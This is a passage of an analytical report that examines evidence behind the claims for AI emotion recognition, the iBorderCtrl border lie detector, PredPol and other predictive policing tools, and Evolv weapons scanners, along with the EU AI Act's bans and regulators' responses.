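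HireVue had a defence that doesn't depend on any theory of emotion. It built its models from data on employers' top performers, so a smile might help predict success in a shop job whether or not the person smiling was happy. An employer could test that by hiring people with a range of scores and comparing their later work. Zuloaga's percentages show only how much facial data contributed to the model, not how well the model picked good employees. A claim to measure emotional intelligence would need separate evidence.

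The company also published the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", which leaves open whether the scores predict anything. The auditors looked at one representative use, hiring people early in their careers. They recommended checking for bias against different accents, and found that minority applicants more often gave very short answers, which the system had trouble scoring.

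EPIC also exaggerated when it said that more than 700 companies relied on the assessments. HireVue had roughly 700 customers in total, and Parker told Kahn that only about 20 percent of them, or about 140 companies, used the predictive scoring. The others had people review the videos.

After dropping facial analysis, HireVue still offered a measure of "emotional intelligence", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but now based it mostly on what applicants said. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that there was no credible causal link between intonation or word choice and success at work either.

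An Illinois law that took effect in January 2020 requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. HireVue supported the law, which doesn't require anyone to show that the software works.

### Classrooms and corridors

Schools have bought emotion recognition to track attention, catch cheating and prevent violence. EPIC's comments to the Dutch regulator describe classrooms in China where cameras reportedly photographed pupils every second and classed them as focused or distracted. One Chinese company combined emotion readings with grades and had a category, the "falsely earnest type", for pupils who listened attentively but did badly. In 2017 a Paris business school used eye tracking and facial analysis to alert professors when students in online classes seemed to lose interest.

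These products assume that a camera can detect whether a pupil is paying attention. But a pupil can think about the lesson while looking out of the window, or stare at the board without thinking about it. The "falsely earnest" label shows how a vendor can protect this assumption from contrary evidence, by treating a mismatch between a pupil's grades and the camera's reading as a fault in the pupil.

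American schools bought microphones that were supposed to detect aggression in voices before a fight began. The news organisation ProPublica examined one such product in 2019. Its developers had trained it on sound from a Dutch pub district. In tests, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. The microphones could also record and store pupils' conversations, which intruded on privacy whether or not they detected aggression accurately.

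### The lie detector at the border

iBorderCtrl was a research project to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at the EU's land borders, and it received about €4.5 million in EU funding. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University developed its lie detector. The promised benefits included less work for border guards and fewer "subjective errors", according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*.

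A traveller answered questions at home from a cartoon policeman on a screen while a webcam filmed them. The software measured 38 features, such as blinks, head movements and reddening of the face, which the project called "biomarkers of deceit". A neural network scored each answer as truthful or deceptive. At the border, a guard scanned the traveller's code and saw the result on a tablet.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the developers' test of the system. They filmed 32 people answering 13 questions while playing either truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive travellers received a false identity and packed a suitcase with soap powder as pretend drugs. The system correctly identified 73.66 percent of deception and 75.55 percent of truthfulness.

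*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) criticizes this test. The developers had cut their videos into 86,586 training examples, but these came from only 32 people, of whom 22 were white Europeans and 22 were men. Although the developers scored the network on people it had not trained on, the sample was so small that, if each person counts as one trial, chance alone could move a result of 75 percent by about 15 points either way. The participants were also acting, so they had less to fear from the interview than a real smuggler would, and perhaps less than an honest refugee.

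Even if the system had stayed as accurate at the border, most of the people it accused would have been honest, because most travellers are honest. The table uses an assumed rate of 100 liars per 10,000 travellers. The second row uses 85 percent accuracy, which Keeley Crockett, one of the developers, was "quite confident" of reaching, according to The Mancunion's *Lie detectors*.

| Accuracy | Liars flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flagged travellers who lied |
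|---|---|---|---|
| As reported in the test | 74 | 2,421 | 3% |
| 85% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |

Guards could limit the harm by treating a flag as a reason for a few more questions, but they would still question about a quarter of all travellers and miss a quarter of the liars. The US National Research Council had already warned in 2003 that the polygraph would produce large numbers of false positives in mass screening, even if it worked as well as its sellers said. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions had also spent £2.4 million over three years on a voice-based lie detector before deciding that it was not useful.

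In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter tried iBorderCtrl before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four of her answers false. That is almost exactly the error rate for honest people in the developers' own test, though one person's result proves little.

iBorderCtrl held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Airport Technology reported that Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, accused the European Commission of withholding information on the system's accuracy and bias, and that the Commission replied that iBorderCtrl was a research project. In September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice denied access to documents about the publicly funded project, citing commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*.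 The public therefore could not see the evidence it needed to judge the claim.

### How the ban came about

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not ban emotion recognition. For most uses, it required only that people be told about the software and that their data get some extra protection. It classed systems for police and border authorities as high-risk.

Campaigners objected that a duty to notify people would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis. A coalition including Access Now and European Digital Rights called emotion recognition pseudoscience and cited the psychological research against it. The EU's data-protection authorities had already said in June 2021 that inferring emotions with AI was "highly undesirable and should be prohibited", with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban covering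 workplaces, education, police and border control. Negotiators removed police and border control from the ban in the final talks.

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act now bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44* cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match the three tests that Barrett and her co-authors applied. It also objects that the systems are intrusive, and that workers and pupils have less power than the employers and schools that would use them.

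The Commission approved non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* analyse what they cover:

| Use | Position under the Act and guidelines |
|---|---|
| Reading job applicants' emotions from their faces or voices | Banned, since the workplace includes recruitment |
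| Inferring from a student's voice that he or she is furious | Banned |
| Monitoring office staff for stress or burnout | Banned, since general wellbeing is not a medical reason |
| Detecting tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents | Allowed, since tiredness is a physical state |
| Reading the emotions of call-centre customers | High-risk, but allowed |
| Inferring emotions from written text | Outside the ban |

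The difference between banned and permitted software can be small. For example, software may detect a smile as long as it does not infer that the person is happy. A vendor could sell an employer software that counts smiles and leave the employer to infer how the person feels.

The ban is also limited to biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour, such as those of a face, voice or heartbeat. HireVue's old facial scoring could fall under the ban if it inferred applicants' emotions. A system that judged a written transcript of the same interview would not be banned, though the Act has other rules for hiring software. The guidelines therefore leave room for a vendor to keep making a doubtful claim by switching from biometric data to text.

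### Why ban it only in some places?

If emotion recognition systems don't work, they won't work on travellers or suspects either. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) argues that the Act reverses the precautionary principle, because it acknowledges serious doubts about the science but bans the technology only in narrow circumstances. EPIC wants the technology banned in all circumstances.

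Unequal power doesn't explain why the ban leaves out border control. A traveller facing a border guard has less power than most employees and, unlike a job applicant, can't look elsewhere. Sharma attributes the narrower ban to political compromise, which explains it more convincingly than anything in the recital.

The better defence of the Act is that the high-risk category deals with bad products by making suppliers document how accurate their systems are. That could work if regulators ask for the right evidence. iBorderCtrl's developers had an accuracy figure, but it was of little use to a border guard. A supplier should have to show how often the system is right about the people it will be used on, and how many innocent people it will flag.

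The medical exception is easier to justify. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to products that carry the EU's mark for approved medical devices, so somebody must have assessed the product for that use. A device could still be useful for an individual patient whose doctor knows the context, even though the evidence for reading a stranger's face at an interview is poor.

Data-protection law can also restrict some uses that the ban does not cover. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's privacy rules by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees were in a weak position to object. Its decision did not depend on whether the software identified emotions correctly.

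### If the software improves

An argument based on errors can weaken as the technology improves, as happened with facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured a steep fall in its error rates over years of testing. This weakened the objection that the software was too unreliable for police to use. It also strengthened the objection that police could track everyone who crosses a public square, because accurate software is better at tracking people.

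Emotion recognition may not improve in the same way. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so NIST can mark each answer right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for emotions. Barrett and her co-authors found no measurement of the body or brain that reliably identifies a particular emotion, and most studies rely on people's own reports or on an observer's judgement. A vendor could report rising accuracy for years just by matching such reports or judgements more closely. Lie detection is easier to test, at least in a laboratory where the researcher knows who is lying, so a vendor could demonstrate a better lie detector there first.

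If a system could read feelings accurately, Recital 44's scientific reason for the ban would no longer apply, but its other reason, intrusion, would become more urgent. An employer who can really detect resentment in a meeting intrudes further into an employee's mind than one whose software is unreliable. A ban can therefore remain justified as the technology improves, provided that lawmakers don't defend it only on the ground that the technology fails. EPIC argues both that the technology fails and that it harms privacy and autonomy whether or not it works.

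Two American senators have raised different concerns about emotion recognition. Jeff Merkley fears that governments could pick dissidents out of a crowd, which would require a very accurate system. Ron Wyden, who supported the EU's proposed ban in June 2023, called the technology "bunk science". Wyden's description fits the evidence better, and it is a reason to protect job applicants and pupils now. But that reason would weaken if the software improved, and Merkley's fear would then become realistic.

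In 2024 Sharma found no major US federal policy on emotion recognition, and only a few state and local laws, mostly limited to notice and bias audits. The EU has protected job applicants and pupils, but it still allows police to use emotion recognition, which is the use that worried Merkley. It classes these systems as high-risk, but police do not have to tell people about them when detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

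## Predictive policing software

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Police use location forecasts to send patrols to particular blocks for a few hours. They also use risk scores to rank individuals by how likely they are to commit a crime or become the victim of one.

The best-known product, PredPol, forecast where crimes would occur, and its makers advertised it as twice as accurate as police analysts. That was roughly true in the founders' own Los Angeles trials, where it correctly predicted the locations of about 5 percent of crimes, compared with 2 percent for analysts. There is no good evidence that the software reduced crime more than ordinary patrols of known trouble spots. Police departments and cities gave it up mostly because of bias, cost and disuse, and hardly any did so because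 they feared it would be too effective.

### From crime reports to patrol boxes

Academics in California developed PredPol with the Los Angeles and Santa Cruz police and released it in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The software's method comes from seismology. An earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and the founders assumed that a burglary likewise makes further burglaries on the same block more likely.

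Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe how the software turns crime reports into a patrol map:

1. It divides the area into squares 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side.
2. It gives each square a background rate, estimated from the past year of reported crimes there.
3. Each new crime pushes up the rate in its square, and the increase then fades.
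4. Every day it ranks the squares and marks the top 20 for each shift on a map.

In symbols, the expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly this effect fades. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ.

The aftershock term is supposed to move the boxes as crimes occur. In one Los Angeles division, though, the boxes largely stayed on the same high-crime blocks. The next day, 97 percent of them were in the same place, and after thirty days 62 percent still were.

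Commanders handed out the maps at the start of a shift and asked officers to "get in the box" when they had no calls to answer. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company said that leaving out race removed any possibility of civil rights violations.

### "Twice as accurate"

PredPol made this claim well before it published any evidence. In 2012 and 2013 its representative Donnie Fowler was trying to sell the software to the San Francisco police. He wrote in his e-mail signature that its predictions were "twice as accurate as those made by vet cops", according to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013). Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, traces the company's later versions of the claim to the 2015 paper by Mohler and his co-authors.

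In the accuracy tests, the software and a police analyst each picked 20 squares per shift. The researchers counted crimes only in squares that were not given to officers, since a patrol might have prevented a predicted crime and made a correct forecast look wrong. The table gives the share of targeted crimes that fell inside the squares.

| Police area | Random boxes | Police analyst | Software |
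|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Maidstone, Kent (UK) | 0.1% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent (UK) | 0.1% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

The claim of double accuracy holds up in Los Angeles, but the gain in Kent was smaller. In all three places, more than 90 percent of the crimes happened outside the software's boxes, though the boxes covered at most slightly more than 1 percent of the land.

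The analysts were also fairly weak competition. None of the three did significantly better than a simple map of the previous week's crimes would have. Across the study's five areas, 8 to 19 percent of the squares that analysts chose had no crime during the experiment. The software may have done better mainly because it used data from a longer period, a full year. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat maps of long-term hot spots, but they did not include such a map in the field trials.

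The paper's design was better than that of most research on policing, and it disclosed its authors' interests, but none of the seven was independent of both PredPol and its customers. Five held stock in the company, including two who had founded it, and the other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials.

When Fowler began writing to San Francisco in July 2012, one trial had finished, in the Foothill division of Los Angeles. There, 6.4 percent of crimes occurred inside the software's boxes and 3.2 percent inside the analyst's. The company may therefore have had a basis for its claim, but a buyer could not have checked it. The Los Angeles trials covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but Fowler told San Francisco that PredPol also predicted robbery, assault and drug crime.

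### Did it reduce crime?

Better forecasts help only if police can act on them effectively. Police Magazine's *PredPol Rolls Out Crime Prediction Technology* (2013) reported that burglaries and car thefts had fallen by 12 to 25 percent in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz after police started using the software. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence of the software's effect.

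The Los Angeles field trials were a much better test. On each of 510 days across three divisions, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's at random, and nobody told them there were two kinds. Mohler and his co-authors reported that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent.

This figure compares crime under average patrols in the software's boxes with crime under no patrols there, which the researchers estimated from the relationship between patrol time and crime. It does not compare the software with the analysts. For every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the boxes, there were 0.98 fewer crimes on the software's days (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer on the analysts' days (standard error 0.51). Only the first effect is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects, 0.51, has a standard error of about 0.67 and could easily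 be chance.

Patrol time was not random either. Officers visit boxes when they have no calls to answer, so they have more time for it on days with little crime. Patrol time could therefore be higher when crime was lower even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Because days were randomly assigned to the software's map or the analyst's, there is a simpler comparison, which is total crime under each. In Foothill, there were 346 targeted crimes on the software's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. In North Hollywood, the average was 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. These figures don't show that the software reduced crime, though they don't rule out a small reduction.

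CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, overstates the 7.4 percent result. It presents the figure as a statistically significant fall "compared with patrols based on crime analyst predictions". A police chief reading this would have concluded that the software reduced crime more than the analysts' predictions did, but the trial did not establish that.

RAND, a US research institute, evaluated a different forecasting model, which the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built. In 2012, three districts received maps of 400-foot squares where the model predicted property crime in the coming month, while three others used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

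RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. Six districts were too few to detect a modest effect, and the police did not carry out the experiment as planned. Commanders never held the monthly strategy meetings, and patrol hours fell by more than 60 percent. In the first four months, when effort was high, crime in two districts fell 35 percent relative to their comparison districts, but the improvement did not last. RAND could not tell whether the tactics or the extra hours had caused the drop. It also suggested that the forecasts may have added too little to an ordinary crime map to make a difference. The predicted hot spots changed so slowly that staff needed to run the model only once a month.

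### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago police began using the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model behind it. For each person, it counted how many of the people arrested with them later became homicide victims, then added victims who had been arrested with those associates. Police staff reviewed the scores and chose the final names.

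Commander Jonathan Lewin, the official in charge, said in 2014, "This is about saving lives," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), RAND's evaluation of the pilot, found no sign that the list had saved lives. People on it were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not, and the city's homicide rate was already falling when the list came out.

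Of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year, three were on the list. A list of 426 names could not be expected to include most victims in a city of more than two million. About 0.7 percent of the people on it were killed, compared with 0.003 percent of residents who had no criminal record, so the model did identify people in unusual danger. But more than 99 percent of them survived the year, and Saunders and colleagues did not test how well the scores ranked people.

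The police also had no clear plan for helping anyone on the list. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders just told officers to contact the people named, and officers did so.

Those people were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though this was based on only nine arrests in their group and five in the other. The police explained that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects. The model predicted who might become a victim, and nobody had validated it for identifying suspects.

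### The test in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid PredPol $20,500 for its first year. The non-profit newsroom The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared PredPol's forecasts for most of 2018 with the city's crime reports. A forecast counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the predicted box and shift. Shifts lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, and The Markup enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

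Geolitica claimed that the presence of officers in a box deters crime. If so, a forecast that looks wrong may have been right, because a patrol stopped the crime. To account for this, The Markup excluded the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited during the shift, which left 23,631. Fewer than 100 of these matched a reported crime, a hit rate of under half a percent.

Deterrence can't explain that result, because police had not patrolled those predicted crime areas. Adding back the 129 excluded predictions made no significant difference. City officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

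With a hit rate this low, an officer who waited in a box would almost never have seen the predicted crime. The rate was low largely because there were so many boxes. The software issued 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, little more than one a day. Even if each crime had matched exactly one box, the hit rate would have been only 1.4 percent.

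The hit rate also can't show whether the software chose better places than chance. The Markup judged it "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" but published no figure for the darts. A rough one is easy to work out, because Plainfield covers about six square miles:

| Crime | Reported | Expected in random boxes | In the software's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 139 | about 3 | 20 |
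| Burglary | 116 | about 4 | 8 |

This assumes that crimes are spread evenly across the city and the day. The darts comparison is fair for burglary, where the software's small lead could be luck, but too harsh for robbery and assault.

Beating randomly placed boxes is easy, however, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of the blocks. Someone who knew those blocks could have done eleven times better than chance without any software. In Plainfield, the software flagged one block with public housing on 98 percent of days, according to The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J.* data sheet, and local officers would have known about that block without a daily forecast. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the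 software's.

The useful comparison would be between the software's predictions and a plain map of the previous year's crimes. Researchers could start with the data and code that The Markup has published.

Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said that a robbery had taken place 10 feet from a prediction and that he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he wasn't familiar with the robbery and that the department had hardly used the software, if at all. With 80 boxes a day, a few crimes were certain to happen near one, and the company could use those cases as testimonials.

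### Unequal patrols

Two years earlier, reporters had found millions of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 police and sheriff's departments. The neighbourhoods with the most forecasts tended to have more Black, Latino and poor residents than the rest of the city, and those with the fewest were whiter and richer. A few neighbourhoods received more than 11,000 forecasts each.

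The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software mirrored the crimes that victims themselves report. But in federal surveys, white victims of violent crime are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people with higher incomes are less likely to do so than the poor. The forecasts reflect those differences even though the software doesn't use data on race.

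PredPol's founders knew about the problem. In a 2018 paper, they and their colleagues estimated that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not send the study to its customers. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reported that after the killing of George Floyd that year, the company was still offering its software as a remedy for bad policing.

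The evidence of harm has limits. The Markup (2021) could not establish how police responded to individual forecasts, and it found no strong link between forecasts and arrests in the departments that supplied records. Ten of the 38 places did not fit the general pattern. The founders reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or an analyst had drawn the map. That finding counts against the charge that the software made policing worse, but it does little to support the sales claim that it made policing fair.

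Greater accuracy would not remove this kind of bias. If poor neighbourhoods report more crime, a better forecast of reported crime will send more police to them. Those police may then record more offences, which become data for the next forecast. The risk is greatest with drug crimes, where officers largely decide what to look for. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. It targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. By the time of The Markup's investigation, the company was advising customers not to forecast drug crimes, but four departments still did.

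### Why police bought it and why they stopped

Police chiefs at first largely believed the claims. William Bratton, then head of the New York police and formerly of the Los Angeles police, said in 2015 that predictive policing used to be the future and "now it is the present", according to City Journal's *Big Data on the Beat*. In a 2014 survey reported in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 percent of police departments said they were already using it, and 70 percent expected to within two to five years. Fresno signed an $80,000 contract with PredPol in 2016, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Fresno Police Department*.

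The popular fear came from *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The Washington Post's *Police are using software to predict crime* (2016) noted that PredPol was often compared to the film, and that one of its developers said the software was not a crystal ball. He was right, since PredPol never named anyone. The fear fits software that lists people better, but even there it is exaggerated, because Chicago's list never came near the certainty of the film's predictions.

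Few departments that dropped PredPol cited bias. Los Angeles stopped using it in April 2020 after years of protest about bias, but its police chief said the department could no longer afford it. The city's inspector general had found that officers spent less than a minute in most of the areas the software flagged. Guarino said Plainfield dropped the software because the department hardly used it. Elgin's deputy chief called it "policing bias-by-proxy", and his was the only one of the 38 departments to express concern to The Markup about the disparities.

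Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing in June 2020. The ordinance allows an exception only if the council finds that peer-reviewed research has validated the technology and that the technology will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. Oakland followed with a ban. In January 2024, a group of Democratic senators and representatives similarly asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing unless it "is proven not to discriminate" and meets standards for accuracy and effectiveness, as Sharma reports.

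The European Union relied on a different argument, the presumption of innocence. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. It allows software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. According to the Act's preamble, people should be judged on what they have done rather than on what software predicts they will do. EU lawmakers cited doubts about the science to justify banning emotion recognition at work and in education, but the Article 5(1)(d) ban would make just as much sense if the predictions were accurate.

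The ban's wording leaves gaps. Chicago's first list might not have been covered, because it estimated the risk of becoming a victim and police staff reviewed the names. As Sharma points out, the ban also excludes forecasts of where crime will occur, although campaigners had asked for them to be included. These forecasts identify areas rather than individuals, so the presumption of innocence gives less protection to the people who live there.

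The person-based systems have done the clearest harm. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used a list of people it expected to commit crimes, and deputies made more than 12,500 visits to check on them. At least one in ten were minors, according to a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation that The Markup summarises.

In the United States, the choice remains mostly with cities and police departments. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the Justice Department to study crime forecasting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. It said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code.

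Britain, by contrast, announced plans in August 2025 for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to help police predict where crime will happen. In April of that year, the Ministry of Justice had confirmed that it was researching whether data could help identify people likely to kill, and said the work was for research only. Ministers are acting on the hope that forecasts will work, although Kent Police, which hosted PredPol's British trial, dropped the software in 2018 because the force could not show that the forecasts had reduced crime.

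## AI weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It said the scanner used AI to distinguish weapons from harmless belongings, so people could walk in without stopping. Police departments had mostly responded to PredPol's claims by dropping the product, but in Evolv's case a federal regulator, the FTC, challenged the advertising. In November 2024 it accused the company of making false or unsupported claims, and Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. By then more than 800 American schools had the scanners, and many decided to keep them.

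### What Evolv said the scanner could do

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of whatever people carry as they walk through it. Software compares the readings with stored "signatures" of weapons and raises an alarm if it finds a match.

Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, repeatedly claimed that the company's Express scanner could recognise every gun, bomb and large tactical knife in existence, according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). But the security manager at Oakland's airport, which used the scanners, told a colleague that Express would not react if somebody walked through holding a brick of C4 explosive.

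George also insisted that Express was "a weapons detector, not a metal detector". The distinction helped to justify a price that EFF, a digital-rights group, puts at five times that of an ordinary metal detector. Evolv said that visitors could keep their coats and backpacks on, that the scanner could process up to 3,600 people an hour, and that customers would cut labour costs by 70 percent because they needed fewer guards.

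The FTC called the distinction "solely a marketing" one, according to the lawyer Yaron Dori, because Express detects only metallic objects and harmless metal can set it off. That goes a little too far, because a metal detector that could reliably tell a pistol from a laptop would be much better than one that couldn't. Whether the distinction was real therefore depended on how well the software told them apart.

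### Why schools bought it

The United States had 46 school shootings in 2022, more than in any year since at least 1999. That May, a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. At an investor conference the next month, somebody asked Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, whether the company's scanners would have stopped him. George answered that if a person walks through with a weapon, "we're gonna find it, period." But the Uvalde gunman started shooting before he entered the building, so a scanner inside the door would have detected his gun too late.

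Many districts were more worried about the weapons students brought to school on ordinary days. Education Week (2023) reports that Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina found a record 31 guns on students in the 2021–22 school year. Metal detectors could have helped, but only 2.7 percent of public schools used them daily in 2019–20. Evolv offered similar protection without the long lines.

Public money made it easier to decide to buy the scanners. Some districts seem to have used federal Covid relief, and New York State reimbursed the city of Utica for 93% of what it spent on them. George said in March 2023 that Express was in more than 400 school buildings, twice as many as five months earlier.

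Districts wanted to screen pupils out of fear, and the sales claims help explain why they chose this scanner. In Utica, a former superintendent had repeated these claims to the school board, telling it that the system would detect all weapons, including knives.

### The knife in Utica

Utica paid $3.7 million for scanners in 13 schools and installed them in the summer of 2022. That October, a police officer at a parents' evening walked through a scanner twice with his service revolver without setting off an alarm. On October 31, a student carried a knife through the scanner at Proctor High School and repeatedly stabbed another student. The FTC puts the knife's length at seven inches, while the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* puts it at more than nine.

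The district spent another $250,000 on metal detectors for the high school. It kept Express in the other 12 schools because it could not afford replacements. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each because someone had reported it.

Evolv already had evidence of the problem from a 2021 test of Express at a stadium, run by a research centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. The scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 attempts, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 61 percent. It also missed some very small handguns, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

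Evolv published a shorter version of the report that left out these failures and described the testers as "fully independent". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. Evolv replied that it kept public material vague to avoid helping attackers, and that it told customers about the limitations privately. A public list of the weapons that the scanner misses would help an attacker, but that does not justify advertising that the scanner finds every weapon.

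Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage until the month of the stabbing, then "Safe Zones" and later "Safer Zones". The company eventually told the television station WKBW that it had designed Express to detect guns, though the scanner would also alert on many types of knives and some explosives (*How did a knife make it into McKinley High School*).

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Customers can adjust the sensitivity of Evolv's Express scanner. A higher setting misses fewer weapons but triggers more false alarms from laptops, binders and water bottles. The FTC accused Evolv of implying that schools could avoid this trade-off.

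According to the FTC, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The Intercept reports that Evolv had already told the district to use the highest setting after the officer's revolver went undetected, so the timing of the change is unclear. The rate presumably refers to the share of people wrongly flagged rather than the share of alarms that were false, because so few pupils carry weapons that even a good scanner's alarms would mostly be false. In a school of 1,000 pupils, that would mean about 500 unnecessary checks every morning. In Utica, a scanner mistook a seven-year-old's lunch box for a bomb.

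Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

When few people carry weapons, most alarms are false even with a much lower false alarm rate, just as most travellers flagged by iBorderCtrl would have been honest. In the summer of 2024, New York City tried Express at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams called it "good technology" at the launch, according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. Police carried out 2,749 scans and reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

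The scanners wrongly flagged only 4.3 percent of the people scanned, but 118 of the 130 alarms were false. The table compares the trial with seven months of scans in Dorchester County, Maryland, where the schools also recorded the number of weapons found.

| Place | Scans | Alarms | Weapons found | Share of alarms that were weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway | 2,749 | 130 | 12 | 9% |
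| Dorchester County schools | 145,460 | 33,515 | 123 | 0.4% |

The subway scanners found a knife on about one passenger in 229, and police would not say whether the knives were illegal or just permitted tools such as pocket knives. For half of the alarms to be correct, about one passenger in 24 would have had to carry a weapon.

Dorchester did worse than the subway partly because its scanners raised alarms on 23 percent of scans. If they had matched the subway's false alarm rate and found all 123 weapons, about 98 percent of the alarms would still have been false.

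The trial can't show how many guns the scanners missed, because not everyone who passed without an alarm was searched. It also doesn't show that nobody in the subway carries a gun. If one passenger in 1,000 did, even a perfect scanner would have about a 6 percent chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. Anyone with a gun could also have used another entrance.

False alarms undermine the promises about speed and staffing, though a scanner that produces them can still be useful, since a guard can check most bags quickly and ordinary metal detectors react to harmless objects too. In Hemet, California, where false alarms slowed pupils down, an Evolv manager advised the schools to clear threats without working out what had set off the scanner. EFF also warns that an alarm leads police to expect an armed person, which could get someone unarmed hurt.

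### Evidence before advertising

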